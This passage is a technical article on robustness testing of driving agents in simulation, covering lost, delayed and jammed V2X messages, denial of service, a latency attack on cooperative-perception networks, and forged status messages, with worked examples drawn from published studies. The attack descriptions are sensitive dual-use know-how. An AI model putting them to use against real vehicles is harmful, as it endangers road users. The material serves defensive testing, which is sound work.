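# Testing driving agents in simulation with disturbed V2X links, bad weather and sensor noise

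## Connected-driving simulators and the points where a test can disturb them

A driving agent is the software that turns what a vehicle observes into steering, throttle and brake. Engineers can write it as a set of rules, or they can train it, usually as a neural network, on recorded driving or by trial and error in a simulator. They cannot tell from the code of a trained, or "learned", agent how it will behave in conditions missing from its training, so they have to observe it in those conditions.

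Some agents also use vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X), the radio exchange of data between vehicles, roadside units and other road users. The basic V2X message is the status message, a periodic broadcast of a vehicle's position, speed and heading, which European standards call CAM and North American ones BSM. A car can use these messages to detect a vehicle that its own cameras cannot see behind a lorry.

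Testing how a driving agent handles problems with sensors, messages and roads is expensive, dangerous and hard to repeat on a real road. *OpenCAMS* (Ahmad, Abrar and colleagues, 2025) gives these reasons for moving such tests into simulation. The tester runs the agent in artificial traffic, adds a perturbation (any deliberate change to observations, messages, vehicle dynamics or actions) and compares the driving with and without it. The vehicle the agent controls, called the ego vehicle, travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in the worked examples.

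### Three simulators coupled into one

Simulating connected driving requires models of traffic, of vehicles with their sensors and surroundings, and of radio communication. The common open-source programs each do one of these well. SUMO, a traffic simulator, moves thousands of vehicles through a road network using rules for following the car in front and changing lanes. As Ahmad and colleagues note, it has only simplified vehicle dynamics and no three-dimensional scenery, so it cannot produce a camera image. CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine, provides scenery, vehicle physics, weather and sensors: cameras, radar, GPS and LiDAR, a laser scanner that returns a cloud of 3D points. It lacks a radio network and the standard models of traffic flow. OMNeT++ computes how data packets pass through the layers of a radio protocol and whether they arrive, but it needs an outside source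 for vehicle motion. ns-3 is similar.

A test cannot disturb anything that the coupled simulator leaves out. Ahmad and colleagues observe that many platforms join CARLA to SUMO but model communication between vehicles with simplistic assumptions and no protocol layers. A tester on such a platform can still delete messages by hand, but cannot simulate the losses that a crowded channel would cause. *Integrating Cybersecurity in V2X* (Gularte, da Costa and colleagues, 2024) reviews the available tools and discusses four attacks that simulation can represent: jamming (drowning the channel in noise), spoofing (sending under a false identity), denial of service (flooding the network with requests) and eavesdropping. Eavesdropping matters for privacy, but a robustness test can ignore it because it doesn't change what the agent receives.

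The coupled programs must also share the same simulation time. CARLA and SUMO advance in steps, while OMNeT++ jumps from one event to the next. OpenCAMS synchronizes them by completing the traffic update, the ego vehicle's sensing and control, and the message exchange within each tick of a common clock. For this, CARLA must run in what its documentation page *Foundations* calls synchronous mode, where the server computes one step and then waits for the user's program to send the next tick. In the default mode, the server runs as fast as it can, and a slow agent loses or mixes up data.

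With the 0.05 s step in CARLA's own example, the ego vehicle moves 1 m per step. If the agent reads its messages once per step, a message sent at the start of the step has the same effect whether it takes 10 ms or 40 ms to arrive. Longer steps hide larger differences in delay, and according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, from the documentation of an older version, the physics becomes unreliable above 0.1 s. Camera images also usually lag by a couple of frames, and two frames at this step are 0.1 s, or 2 m of travel. Unless the program waits for the right image, even the undisturbed baseline includes this delay.

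Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, show how such a machine works when its purpose is attack. Their framework joins CARLA, SUMO and Artery, a V2X simulator on top of OMNeT++ that implements the European message standards. One configuration file sets the scenario, the sensors and the attack. Each pass through the main loop then runs as follows:

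1. Artery advances the clock by one step and makes SUMO do the same.
2. A coordinating module copies the vehicle states from SUMO to CARLA. If the tester defined the scenario in CARLA, it copies them the other way.
3. Artery updates its own record of all vehicles, then generates and sends their status messages.
4. The framework stores the sensor data, or passes them on in the format of ROS 2, a common software layer for robots.

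The paper is inconsistent about which component controls the timing. Its overview describes SUMO as the central synchronisation controller, but the loop and the description of the coordinating module give that role to Artery. Anyone reproducing a test with delayed messages would have to check the code to find out which is correct.

The framework can alter LiDAR points, forge status messages and shift GPS positions (its library of false-message attacks is covered under V2X deception). Anagnostopoulos and colleagues recorded 3,000 frames, or five minutes of driving, and attacked SECOND, a neural network that finds objects in LiDAR data. Moving points by at most 10 cm reduced its mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, to 73.2% of the clean value. Adding 300 points reduced it to 78.5%, and removing 1% of the points reduced it to 91.8%. These results apply only to a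 perception model, and the paper reports no measurements of V2X attacks or of a driving policy.

### The driving task as a partially observable game

To say exactly where a perturbation enters, one needs a model of the whole loop. Palanisamy (2019), in *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one together with MACAD-Gym, a CARLA-based platform for training several driving agents at once. He describes connected driving as a partially observable Markov game, a tuple ⟨I, S, A, O, T, R⟩:

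- I is the set of agents, and S the set of states of the vehicles they control.
- A and O hold the joint actions and the joint observations, one component per agent.
- T gives the probability of the next state and observations, given the present state and the joint action.
- R gives each agent i its own reward Rᵢ.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and actions, not on earlier history. "Partially observable" means that no agent has access to the full state. The model is a game because the other drivers may have their own aims and may also be learning. With a single agent, it reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual setting for one robot with imperfect sensors.

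Palanisamy splits a connected vehicle's input into two parts. The first is the sensor reading φ(sᵢ, E), where sᵢ is the state of the agent's own vehicle, E is the state of the environment, and φ is a function that degrades the true state, as every camera and LiDAR does. The second is the V2X message mᵢ, which gives partial information about other vehicles and about places outside the sensors' reach. The policy chooses an action aᵢ from [φ(sᵢ, E), mᵢ] to maximize the discounted sum of future rewards. Palanisamy notes that shared observations can push φ towards the identity, meaning no degradation. The message thus serves as an additional sensor, and a false message can do harm in places the agent's own sensors cannot check.

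As Palanisamy acknowledges, games of this kind are intractable except in special cases. This matters little for testing, because a tester holds the policy fixed and only needs to run the game many times.

The paper also sorts driving environments by three characteristics. Tasks can be independent, cooperative, competitive or mixed. Agents can be of one type or several, and may or may not communicate. Environments can be fully or partially observable and synchronous or asynchronous, and can also be "adversarial".

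### Four injection points

An injection point is a place in the simulation loop where a perturbation enters. Palanisamy's model has four natural injection points, though he does not list them.

| Injection point | Term in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor observation | φ(sᵢ, E) | Snowflakes produce false LiDAR points |
| Received message | mᵢ | A status message arrives late or with a wrong position |
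| Transition | T | Ice lowers the grip of the tyres |
| Action | aᵢ | The brakes apply half of the commanded force |

One physical cause may need several entries. For example, rain blurs the camera image and wets the road, so a test that changes only the image leaves the simulated road dry.

Palanisamy's "adversarial" environments fit the same scheme. He uses the word for any environmental condition that can "stochastically impair" the agents, and gives three examples. The environment can alter the V2X channel, which affects the received message. It can contain snow, rain or ice, which affect the observation, the transition or both. A tester can also inject "impulse"/noise. Palanisamy does not specify where. Sensor readings are the obvious place, but the phrase would also cover noise on the controls.

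He proposed these tests but did not run them. His one reported experiment put three cars at a three-way intersection with a stop sign in one of CARLA's towns. Each car had a learned policy that took a 168-by-168-pixel camera image and chose among nine combinations of steering, throttle and brake. The cars did not communicate, so there were no messages to disturb, and the configuration lists a single weather setting. The cars learned to cross without colliding and within the time limit. This shows that the platform can train agents, but it gives no evidence about their robustness to any of the three disturbances.

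### Random and adversarial perturbations

Palanisamy uses "adversarial" even for rain, which nobody chooses in order to cause a crash, so the term covers two different kinds of test. A random perturbation comes from a fixed distribution, regardless of the harm it does. An adversarial perturbation is one that a person or algorithm chooses, within stated limits, to make the agent fail.

Suppose a vehicle ahead sends ten status messages a second for ten seconds, and the channel loses each message with a probability of 10%. About ten of the hundred messages will be lost, mostly one at a time. An adversary with a budget of ten losses would delete the ten messages sent just after the vehicle ahead begins to brake, so the ego vehicle would travel 20 m without an update. The chance that random loss removes all ten of those messages is one in ten billion, so no feasible number of random runs would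 produce this case. Both tests delete about 10% of the messages, but the random test estimates how often the agent fails in such conditions, while the adversarial test searches for any failure within its loss budget. If the adversary finds none, one may still exist, because the search may have been poor.

Anagnostopoulos and colleagues include both random noise and deliberate manipulation in one framework and call both attacks. Their "random bias attack" adds a uniformly distributed error to the GPS position, and they themselves compare it to natural GPS noise. Their LiDAR attack also starts with small uniform noise, but then adjusts the points over 40 rounds in the direction that most increases the detector's error, with a cap on how far each point may move. They do not report the effect of random displacements of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the fall to 73.2% is due to noise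 and how much to the deliberate adjustment.

An adversary can also be another road user. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) trained two cars to drive from camera images, froze their policies, and then trained a third car that was rewarded for making them fail. The third car had no access to the victims' network weights or camera input, but its training used their actions. Among other things, it learned to steer off the road while crossing an intersection, and the sight of this disturbed the victims' driving. The sensors and the physics worked normally throughout. Once the third car's policy is fixed, its behaviour is part of the transition function from the victims' point of view. Sharif and Marijan then retrained the victims against the adversary, a form of robust reinforcement learning, and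 report fewer collisions and fewer departures from the road. The policies were learned and the perturbation was adversarial in the strict sense, but these cars exchanged no messages either.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the agent receives recorded data, and the tester compares its planned path with the recorded one. The agent's decisions do not affect what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the agent's commands move the vehicle, so a small error in one step alters the next observation and can grow.

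Open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree badly. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested learned policies both ways on V2XBench, its CARLA-based benchmark with roadside sensors. UniMM-V2X had the lowest open-loop error, an average of 1.03 m between planned and recorded positions, but its closed-loop driving score was only 49.26 out of 100. AURORA, the paper's own system, had an error of 1.60 m and a score of 76.02. Both used the same controller to turn planned paths into commands. A version of AURORA without roadside data had almost the same open-loop error as the full one, 1.63 m, but scored 52.09. AURORA's developers ran the comparison, so it is worth repeating, but even allowing for that, open-loop error was a poor guide to how these policies drove.

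This limits what open-loop robustness figures can show. In *Defer to Plan*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a closed-loop driving score of 79.72 for their learned V2X policy without disturbance. They tested it with late roadside data only in open loop, where a delay of 600 ms raised the average path error from 0.599 m to 0.613 m, an increase of 2.3%. However, the ego vehicle travels 12 m in 600 ms, and because the test used a recording, the agent never had to deal with the results of its slightly worse plan. The test therefore does not show whether the driving score would have held up as well.

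### Driving score and time to collision

The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route that the agent completes by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic infractions. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of a public competition for driving agents, define the factor as

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ counts the infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle, 0.40 for running a red light. An agent that completes 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light has P = 1 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 0.476 and a driving score of 42.9.

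The same drive scores 90 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 37.8 under the earlier rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, which multiply the score by 0.60 for each vehicle hit and 0.70 for each red light run. The organisers of the CARLA leaderboard dropped these rules because they rewarded agents for stopping early. For example, an agent that hits vehicles at even intervals, four over a full route, scores 18.0 under the old rules if it stops halfway and 13.0 if it finishes. Under the new rules, it scores 20.8 if it stops halfway and 26.3 if it finishes.

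The formula also gives a score of 50 to an agent that completes the whole route but hits one pedestrian, and only 20 to an agent that loses its sensors after 20% of the route and stops safely. For many purposes the second agent handled the disturbance better, so testers who add perturbations should count collisions separately, alongside the score.

Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable either. CoDriving, an earlier learned V2X system, scored 77.15 in tests by Li and colleagues and 56.75 in tests by Xu and colleagues, who retrained it for their own, different routes. The useful measure is how much one agent's score changes on the same routes when the perturbation is switched on.

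Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before two road users collide if they keep moving as assumed. For two vehicles in one lane at constant speeds, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. If the ego vehicle at 20 m/s is 36 m behind a car at 8 m/s, TTC is 36 / 12 = 3 s. The lowest TTC during a run shows near misses, which do not affect the driving score. Assuming constant speed can make TTC misleading. Two cars 5 m apart, both at 20 m/s, have an infinite TTC, but it would become finite as soon as the front car braked.

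### One simulation step at 20 m/s

The ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, and a stationary car blocks the lane 60 m ahead, so TTC is 3 s. The step lasts 0.05 s. Without a perturbation, the LiDAR returns a distance of 60 m, a status message from the stationary car confirms it, and the agent commands full braking. With a friction coefficient of 0.8 (the largest force a tyre can pass to the road divided by the load it carries), the ego vehicle can slow by 0.8 × 9.81 = 7.85 m/s². At the end of the step it is travelling at 19.61 m/s with 59 m to go, and if it keeps braking it stops after a total of 25.5 m.

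*Sensor observation.* The tester deletes the LiDAR points that belong to the stationary car. The message still reports the obstacle, so the outcome depends on how the agent weighs the message against LiDAR data that shows an empty road. If the agent relies on the LiDAR and drives on, it begins the next step at 20 m/s with 59 m left.

When the test disturbs the received message, the LiDAR works, but the message places the stationary car 90 m ahead. The time to collision (TTC) calculated from the message is 4.5 s, while the real TTC is still 3 s. The tester has to calculate TTC from the simulator's true state, because otherwise the perturbation corrupts the measurement as well as the agent's input.

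*Action.* The agent receives correct data and commands full braking, but the tester passes on only half the force. If this also halves the deceleration, the speed after this step is 19.80 m/s and the stopping distance is 51 m, which leaves 9 m to spare.

*Transition.* The data and command are correct and the brakes work, but the friction coefficient is 0.3. The car decelerates at no more than 2.94 m/s², would need 68 m to stop, and hits the obstacle at about 6.8 m/s. After the first step its speed is 19.85 m/s, only 0.24 m/s above that of the car on the dry road. That difference leads to a crash only after dozens of further steps, each starting from the result of the last. An open-loop test would miss the crash because the car's motion is recorded and doesn't respond to the lower friction.

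## Lost, late and jammed V2X messages

A test of message delivery changes whether and when each V2X message reaches the agent, but not its content. The tester can delete or delay packets between the simulated radio and the agent. They can also simulate a cause, such as too many vehicles on one channel or a jammer, and have the simulator compute which messages get through.

### Setting the loss rate or computing it

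With a fixed setting, the tester writes two numbers into the configuration, say 30% loss and 200 ms delay, and the software applies them to every message. This works with any driving simulator, takes almost no computing time and gives a clean curve of driving score against loss rate. But the loss and delay stay the same whether the sending car is 10 m or 400 m away, and whether the road is empty or full of traffic.

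A network simulator can use signal strength and noise to compute which messages are lost. Nagy, Pethő and colleagues do this in *Investigating the Safety Effects of Degraded Wireless Performance* for IEEE 802.11p, the version of Wi-Fi made for vehicles. The transmitter sends at 23 dBm, or 200 mW, and every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. A 5.9 GHz signal loses about 88 dB over 100 m of free space, so it arrives at about −65 dBm. The thermal noise in a 10 MHz channel is about −104 dBm, which leaves the signal 39 dB above the noise. Doubling the distance weakens the signal by another 6 dB, and a random term with a standard deviation of 3.7 dB represents the effect of obstacles. The receiver misses a signal that is too weak, and cannot decode a stronger one if noise has corrupted too many bits.

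Nagy and colleagues tested a rule-based cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) that relied only on messages from the vehicle ahead to keep its distance. The ego vehicle drove at 25 m/s towards a car travelling at 11.11 m/s. With 10 dB of added noise and a fast but fragile modulation, the first message got through at about 100 m, and the controller still slowed down in time. With 20 dB, the first message got through only at less than 25 m. At 25 m the time to collision is 25 / 13.89 = 1.8 s, which is when the simulated emergency brake triggers. The car then stopped in time only if the messages carried more error correction. A fixed loss rate cannot reproduce this pattern, in which every message fails until the other car is close.

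Channel load also affects delay and loss, because all nearby vehicles share the channel. Malik (2026), in *On the evaluation of the impact of jamming attacks*, a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, simulates vehicles that each broadcast ten 200-byte messages a second. At the simulated data rate of 6 Mbit/s, one message occupies the channel for 0.27 ms, so 375 vehicles would fill it completely, even without headers and pauses. Delay and loss both rise well before that point, because vehicles have to wait for a gap or transmit over one another. Malik's platoon of four and the two cars of Nagy and colleagues are far below this load, so neither study tests a crowded channel.

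The accuracy of a computed loss rate also depends on the radio model. Malik uses free-space loss, which ignores reflections from the road and buildings, and calls this simplistic. A fixed rate measured on a real road may be more accurate.

### Independent losses and bursts

In the independent-loss model, the channel loses each message with the same probability, whether or not the previous one was lost. Real channels often behave differently. For example, a lorry that drives between two cars can block many messages in a row.

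The usual model for this is the Gilbert-Elliott model, named after two Bell Labs engineers of the 1960s. The channel is in either a good or a bad state and can switch after each packet. Let a be the probability of going from good to bad, and b that of going from bad to good. The channel then spends a share a / (a + b) of its time in the bad state, and an average visit lasts 1/b packets. If it loses a fraction e_G of packets in the good state and e_B in the bad state, the mean loss rate is

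(b·e_G + a·e_B) / (a + b).

In the simplest version, all messages arrive in the good state and none arrive in the bad state. Suppose the bad state persists from one message to the next with probability 0.8, so b = 0.2. A mean loss of 30% then requires a = 0.086. The probability of losing five given consecutive messages is 0.3 × 0.8⁴ = 0.12. If losses were independent, it would be 0.3⁵ = 0.0024, fifty times lower.

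| At ten messages a second | Independent losses | Two-state channel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss rate | 30% | 30% |
| Average run of lost messages | 1.4 | 5 |
| Probability of losing five given messages in a row | 0.0024 | 0.12 |
| Average time between gaps of five or more | 59 s | 4 s |

An agent that copes with isolated losses may therefore pass a test with 30% independent message loss but fail when the same share is lost in bursts. Bursts also make long outages more likely in random tests. With independent losses at a mean of 10%, random runs would practically never lose ten given consecutive messages. On a two-state channel with the same mean and a persistence of 0.8, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8⁹ = 0.013, or about 1 in 75.

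The value 0.8 is only an example, and a tester should fit both transition probabilities to recorded losses. These probabilities also depend on the message rate. At 20 messages a second, the same lorry blocks twice as many messages, so the persistence has to rise to about 0.89. The tester must also decide whether all senders share one channel state, because a jammer near the ego vehicle blocks messages from every sender at once, while a lorry may block those from only one car.

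### Message age and the distance it costs

Message age is the time between the measurement reported in a message and the moment the receiver uses it. If a vehicle sends ten messages a second and each takes 20 ms to arrive, the newest one the agent holds is between 20 and 120 ms old. Each consecutive loss adds 100 ms to the maximum age, so five losses in a row raise it to 620 ms. Age is a better quantity to record than network delay because it reflects the effect of lost messages as well as late ones.

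Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car, both at 20 m/s, and the car in front brakes at 7.85 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes equally hard but starts 0.5 s later, the gap shrinks by 10 m. Only 1 m of this is lost during the delay. While both cars brake, the ego vehicle is 3.9 m/s faster than the car in front, and the other 9 m are lost by the time both have stopped. An initial gap of 12 m shrinks to 2 m, but if the initial gap is 8 m, the ego vehicle hits the other car at a relative speed of 3.9 m/s. Any extra braking distance on a slippery road adds to this loss.

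The receiver can correct for a message's age if the message carries a timestamp and the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. The receiver assumes that the sender has kept its speed and moves the reported position forward accordingly. If the sender began to brake at 7.85 m/s² just after the measurement, the corrected position is wrong by ½ × 7.85 × t², where t is the message's age. The error is about 1 m after 0.5 s and almost 16 m after 2 s, so the correction works only for small delays.

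### Denial of service in car-following

*Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (Gupta, Ard and colleagues, 2026) tested delays of up to 2 s on a real car. In the vehicle-in-the-loop experiment, an electric car followed a vehicle that existed only in SUMO, so a collision did no damage and the trial could continue. The messages travelled over real V2X radios, from the computer running SUMO to a roadside unit and then to the car.

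The attack was a denial of service, in which the attacker floods the roadside unit with useless packets and genuine messages queue and arrive late. The volume of the flood is the number of attacking clients times the packets each sends per second times the packet size. More clients or a higher sending rate lengthened the delay far more than larger packets did. Gupta and colleagues measured delays of 100 to 2,000 ms under attack, then injected delays based on these measurements into the driving trials so that the trials were repeatable.

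The car used model predictive control, which repeatedly computes the best accelerations for the coming seconds from a forecast of the vehicle ahead. The controller was engineered rather than learned. Its three versions differed in how they obtained the forecast:

- With status sharing, the car receives the leader's present position, speed and acceleration, and assumes that the acceleration will continue until the leader stops or reaches top speed.
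- With intention sharing, the leader broadcasts its planned trajectory as 32 points at intervals of 0.5 s, and the car uses this 16 s plan as its forecast.
- With delay-aware intention sharing, the car also compares timestamps and skips the part of the plan that is already past. A delay of 2 s uses up four of the 32 points. If the plan runs out, the car assumes that the leader has stopped.

Gupta and colleagues ran each of 13 attack scenarios with chains of two and three vehicles. Status sharing led to crashes in seven trials in each configuration, mostly at delays above about 1 s, and its speed-tracking error rose by up to 93% over the same controller's undisturbed run. Neither version of intention sharing led to a collision, and their errors rose by at most 4.8%. Control effort, which measures how hard the controller accelerates and brakes, still rose by up to 76% with plain intention sharing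 and 109% with the delay-aware version, compared with 102% for status sharing.

The remedy works because an old plan is still a good forecast if the leader follows it. This leader was following a scaled-down segment of a standard driving cycle on a 230 m lane, so it was unlikely to depart from its plan. If a child ran into the road, no plan sent beforehand would include the emergency stop. With a delay of 2 s, a follower at 20 m/s would travel 40 m before receiving a plan that included it. Gupta and colleagues name emergency manoeuvres, lost messages and inaccurate plans as remaining risks, and they leave lane changes and intersections for later work.

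### Jamming the radio

A jammer interferes with the radio signal itself. Reception depends on the ratio of the genuine signal's power to the combined power of interference and noise. Veins, the vehicular network simulator that Malik uses, converts this ratio into a bit error rate and then draws a random number to decide whether the packet is received correctly.

The pattern of lost messages depends partly on when the jammer transmits. A constant jammer transmits all the time. A random jammer switches on and off, which produces bursts of losses like those in the two-state model. A reactive jammer saves energy by transmitting only when it detects a genuine message. Deceptive jammers send signals that look legitimate. In the preprint *Evaluation of Jamming Attacks on NR-V2X Systems*, da Silva, Gularte and colleagues (2025) simulate the effect of all four on an overtaking warning and an intersection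 warning, using the 5G-based version of V2X. They also jammed a real signal in the laboratory and report that it degraded as the simulation predicted. The laboratory result supports the radio model but not the simulated effect on driving.

Malik's tool, ComFASE, represents each attack by changing one quantity in the simulated radio. It raises the noise level for barrage jamming, which covers the channel in noise, and the interference for deceptive jamming. For destructive interference, it multiplies the genuine signal by a factor that weakens it. For delay attacks, it raises the propagation time from about a microsecond to at least a second. Malik says this models an attack's effect, not its mechanism. As a result, deceptive jamming in this simulator can destroy messages but cannot fool the receiver.

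The main target was P1, a rule-based controller for platoons, which are groups of vehicles driving close together. P1 keeps a fixed distance between vehicles and depends heavily on messages from the leader and the vehicle in front. It uses radar to correct the spacing but has no radar-based collision avoidance. In one campaign of barrage jamming, 1,475 of 3,575 runs (41%) ended in a collision. When messages stop, each follower keeps applying the last acceleration command it received. If the jamming starts while the platoon is speeding up, the followers keep accelerating after the leader has begun to brake. Jamming that starts during braking does less harm because the vehicles are already slowing down.

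The 41% figure depends on the start times, durations and noise levels the tester chose, so it should not be read as the probability of a crash under jamming. An earlier barrage campaign in the same thesis ended in collisions in 48% of runs. The useful results are the comparison between controllers under identical attacks and the large effect of the start time, which means that a test that always starts the jammer during steady driving could miss the worst case.

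### Perception that arrives too late

Computing time also adds to message age. In cooperative perception, the ego vehicle combines its own sensor data with data from other vehicles to detect objects. In most current systems, the vehicles exchange features, which are compressed maps that a neural network computes from LiDAR points. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that changes the content of these messages in order to slow the victim's perception. The attacker controls one vehicle, knows the victim's model in full and alters the features that vehicle sends.

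The attack exploits the last processing step, non-maximum suppression, which compares the many boxes that the network proposes as possible vehicles and removes duplicates. With M boxes, this takes up to about M² comparisons, so ten times as many boxes can mean a hundred times as many comparisons. The attacker adjusts its features in ten small steps to push as many boxes as possible just over the confidence threshold. It also keeps the boxes small and at a plausible height so that simple checks and the suppression step itself don't discard them quickly. Because the attacker has only the victim's previous frame, it shifts that frame to allow for the vehicles' motion.

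Wang and colleagues tested four perception models on OPV2V, a dataset recorded in CARLA, using a computer from a real test vehicle. They counted an attack as successful if processing a frame took more than 1.5 s. The last column adds the distance the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s while it waits.

| Model | Normal time | Time under attack | Successful attacks | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
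| AttFusion | 0.039 s | 2.98 s | 99.6% | 60 m |
| CoAlign | 0.050 s | 4.08 s | 100% | 82 m |
| V2VAM | 0.042 s | 1.01 s | 15.3% | 20 m |
| Where2comm | 0.051 s | 2.25 s | 96.9% | 45 m |

The abstract claims that the attack slows processing by more than 90 times, to over 3 s per frame, with a 100% success rate. Of the four models, only CoAlign showed all three results. On a much faster graphics card, CoAlign still took 1.73 s under attack, but the other three models exceeded the 1.5 s limit on at most about 1% of frames.

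The attack also reduced detection accuracy to zero for all four models. ROBOSAC, a defence that runs perception repeatedly on different groups of vehicles to find malicious senders, restored much of the accuracy. But each repetition was also slow, so AttFusion's slowdown grew from 81-fold to 778-fold. Limiting the number of boxes helped only partly.

These were open-loop tests of perception models, so no agent drove on the results. In a closed-loop test in CARLA's synchronous mode, the attack would appear harmless, because the server waits for the perception model and 3 s of real computing time takes no simulated time. To represent the delay, the tester has to measure the computing time and hold the result back for the matching number of steps, which is 60 at 0.05 s each.

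### Learned policies trained with delay

The works above tested engineered controllers, warning functions or perception models. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) tested learned driving policies that communicate. They trained the policies in CARLA and transferred them without further training to one-tenth-scale cars. Each car received observations from its neighbours and chose among actions such as keeping its lane, changing lanes and stopping. A safety shield, a separate program based on equations of motion, then changed any command that could lead to a collision.

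Smith and colleagues delayed the neighbours' data during training, either by a fixed number of steps or by a random number between zero and five. In 50 simulated test episodes with a delay of two steps, the full system, which combined this training with a shield, had 2 collisions. A version with the shield but trained without delay had 15, and one trained with delay but without the shield had 42. Most of the protection thus came from the shield, although training with delay also helped. The policy trained with random delay had no collisions when the test delay also varied between zero and five steps. A policy trained with domain randomization, the common practice of adding random noise to observations, had 10 collisions at a delay of two steps. Smith and colleagues did not test packet loss.

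On the small cars, the full system had no collisions on either of two tracks with up to two obstacles, while the alternatives had between zero and five. The paper does not state how many runs these counts cover. The radio link was also not a hard test, because the measured delay was only 10 to 20 ms. The policy makes a decision every 100 ms, and Smith and colleagues expect delays of 50 to 200 ms in real V2X networks. The cars sent data only five times a second, so most of the message age, up to about 220 ms, came from the sending interval. Smith and colleagues also mention a time-varying delay model on the hardware, but it is unclear whether they added artificial delay there. The experiment shows that the policies still work with real sensors, motors and a fast radio link, but the evidence for long delays comes only from simulation.

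### Falling back on the vehicle's own sensors

An agent that loses V2X messages still has its cameras, radar and LiDAR. As Wang and colleagues point out, jamming would only force cooperative perception back to single-vehicle detection, which has a shorter range. This holds only if the agent detects the loss and switches to its own sensors.

Malik built such a switch into the platoon controller. If no new message arrives within 100 ms, version P1B changes to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which follows the vehicle ahead by radar. This version prevented the collisions under both partial and total loss of messages. Another version kept cooperating where it could but widened the gaps between vehicles, and at high noise levels it cut collisions by up to 66%. However, at ten messages a second, losing a single message makes the wait longer than 100 ms, so with 10% random loss P1B would switch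 about once a second and the platoon could hardly keep its close formation.

Malik also tested a less sensitive design, in which software for a remotely driven car responds in stages. It brakes the car when the delay exceeds 150 ms and disconnects after 1,500 ms without contact. Of 1,680 runs with delay, 45% ended in disconnection and 31% in braking, while 7% showed small changes in speed and 16% no effect. Some reactions came slightly early or late, which Malik attributes partly to the car's software running in real time while the network simulator did not.

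To find out whether a learned agent uses its own sensors, the tester can cut all messages mid-run and compare the driving with that of an agent that never had V2X. If the agent that lost its link drives worse, it is probably still relying on old messages or on the absence of new ones. For example, the messages might stop when the stationary car is 60 m ahead of the ego vehicle, in full view of the LiDAR. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the ego vehicle needs 25.5 m to stop, so the agent has about 1.7 s to switch to its sensors and start braking.

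The tester should then repeat the run with the stationary car hidden behind a bend until the last 20 m, where the sensors detect it too late for a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s to stop. The agent can avoid the crash only if it slows to below 17.7 m/s as soon as the messages stop, and further still to allow for its reaction time. An agent that continues at full speed has treated "no message" as "no vehicle". The cruise control in the simulation by Nagy and colleagues did this by design, assuming a vehicle 300 m ahead whenever it received no message. In a learned policy, the same error can depend on whether the software fills the empty input with zeros or the last known value, so the tester should try both.

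## False V2X messages

Tests of false messages change what the messages contain, not how they are delivered. V2X standards use digital signatures to protect against forgery. The sender's software computes a signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it against the sender's certificate. The check fails if someone altered the message on the way or signed it without a valid key. An attacker without a valid key therefore cannot make receivers accept an invented message, but can still jam the radio.

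The signature shows who sent a message, but not that the message is true. A car still signs its messages as usual when its software reports a position 30 m from the real one or its GPS receiver is faulty. *VASP* (Ansari, Petit and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker can sign messages with their own valid credentials or stolen ones, and therefore calls authentication only the first line of defence. The second is misbehaviour detection, software that checks whether a message's content is believable.

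Most tests assume an insider of this kind. The tester either changes the message content before the sender signs it or leaves signatures out of the simulation. The receiver gets the same false data either way, but without signatures one attacker can use any number of identities.

The false content can be a field in a status message, perception data that vehicles share, or a natural-language message, which some recent driving agents exchange. The receiving software handles each type differently, so the attacks and defences differ too.

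### False status fields

An attacker can falsify any field of a status message, including the sender's acceleration and size. Ansari and colleagues built a library of 68 such attacks for the network simulator Veins. Most alter a single field, using a constant value, a constant offset from the true value, random values, random offsets, or values that are far too high or too low. In others, the attacker invents a "ghost" vehicle, for example directly in front of the victim. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues include a smaller set in their CARLA framework: false positions and speeds, a bounded random error, a large position error, and the Sybil attack, in which one sender poses as several vehicles.

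Whether a false value is dangerous depends on how the receiver uses it. If the stationary car 60 m ahead of the ego vehicle reports a speed of 20 m/s, the calculated TTC is infinite instead of 3 s. A test that only raises reported speeds would miss other dangerous errors, because at an intersection a reported speed that is too low can also cause harm. Suppose the ego vehicle and a crossing car are both 60 m from the junction and travelling at 20 m/s, so that both arrive in 3 s. If the crossing car reports 10 m/s, the ego vehicle calculates that the other car will arrive after 6 s and may try to pass first.

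The receiver may also ignore a false message. Ansari and colleagues describe the standard logic of an emergency-brake warning, which requires that the message has its hard-braking flag set and that the sender is in front of the ego vehicle and within a certain distance. A false message with the flag set but a position behind the ego vehicle therefore has no effect. The tester should record whether the false data reached a driving decision, because otherwise a message the receiver ignored can't be distinguished from one it used without harm.

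Ansari and colleagues also rate the risk of each attack. They consider random values a low risk because receivers can filter them out like noise, and ghost vehicles a high risk because they can move plausibly. These ratings are the team's judgments. Measuring the harm requires letting vehicles react to the messages.

### A closed-loop study with 1,870 vehicles

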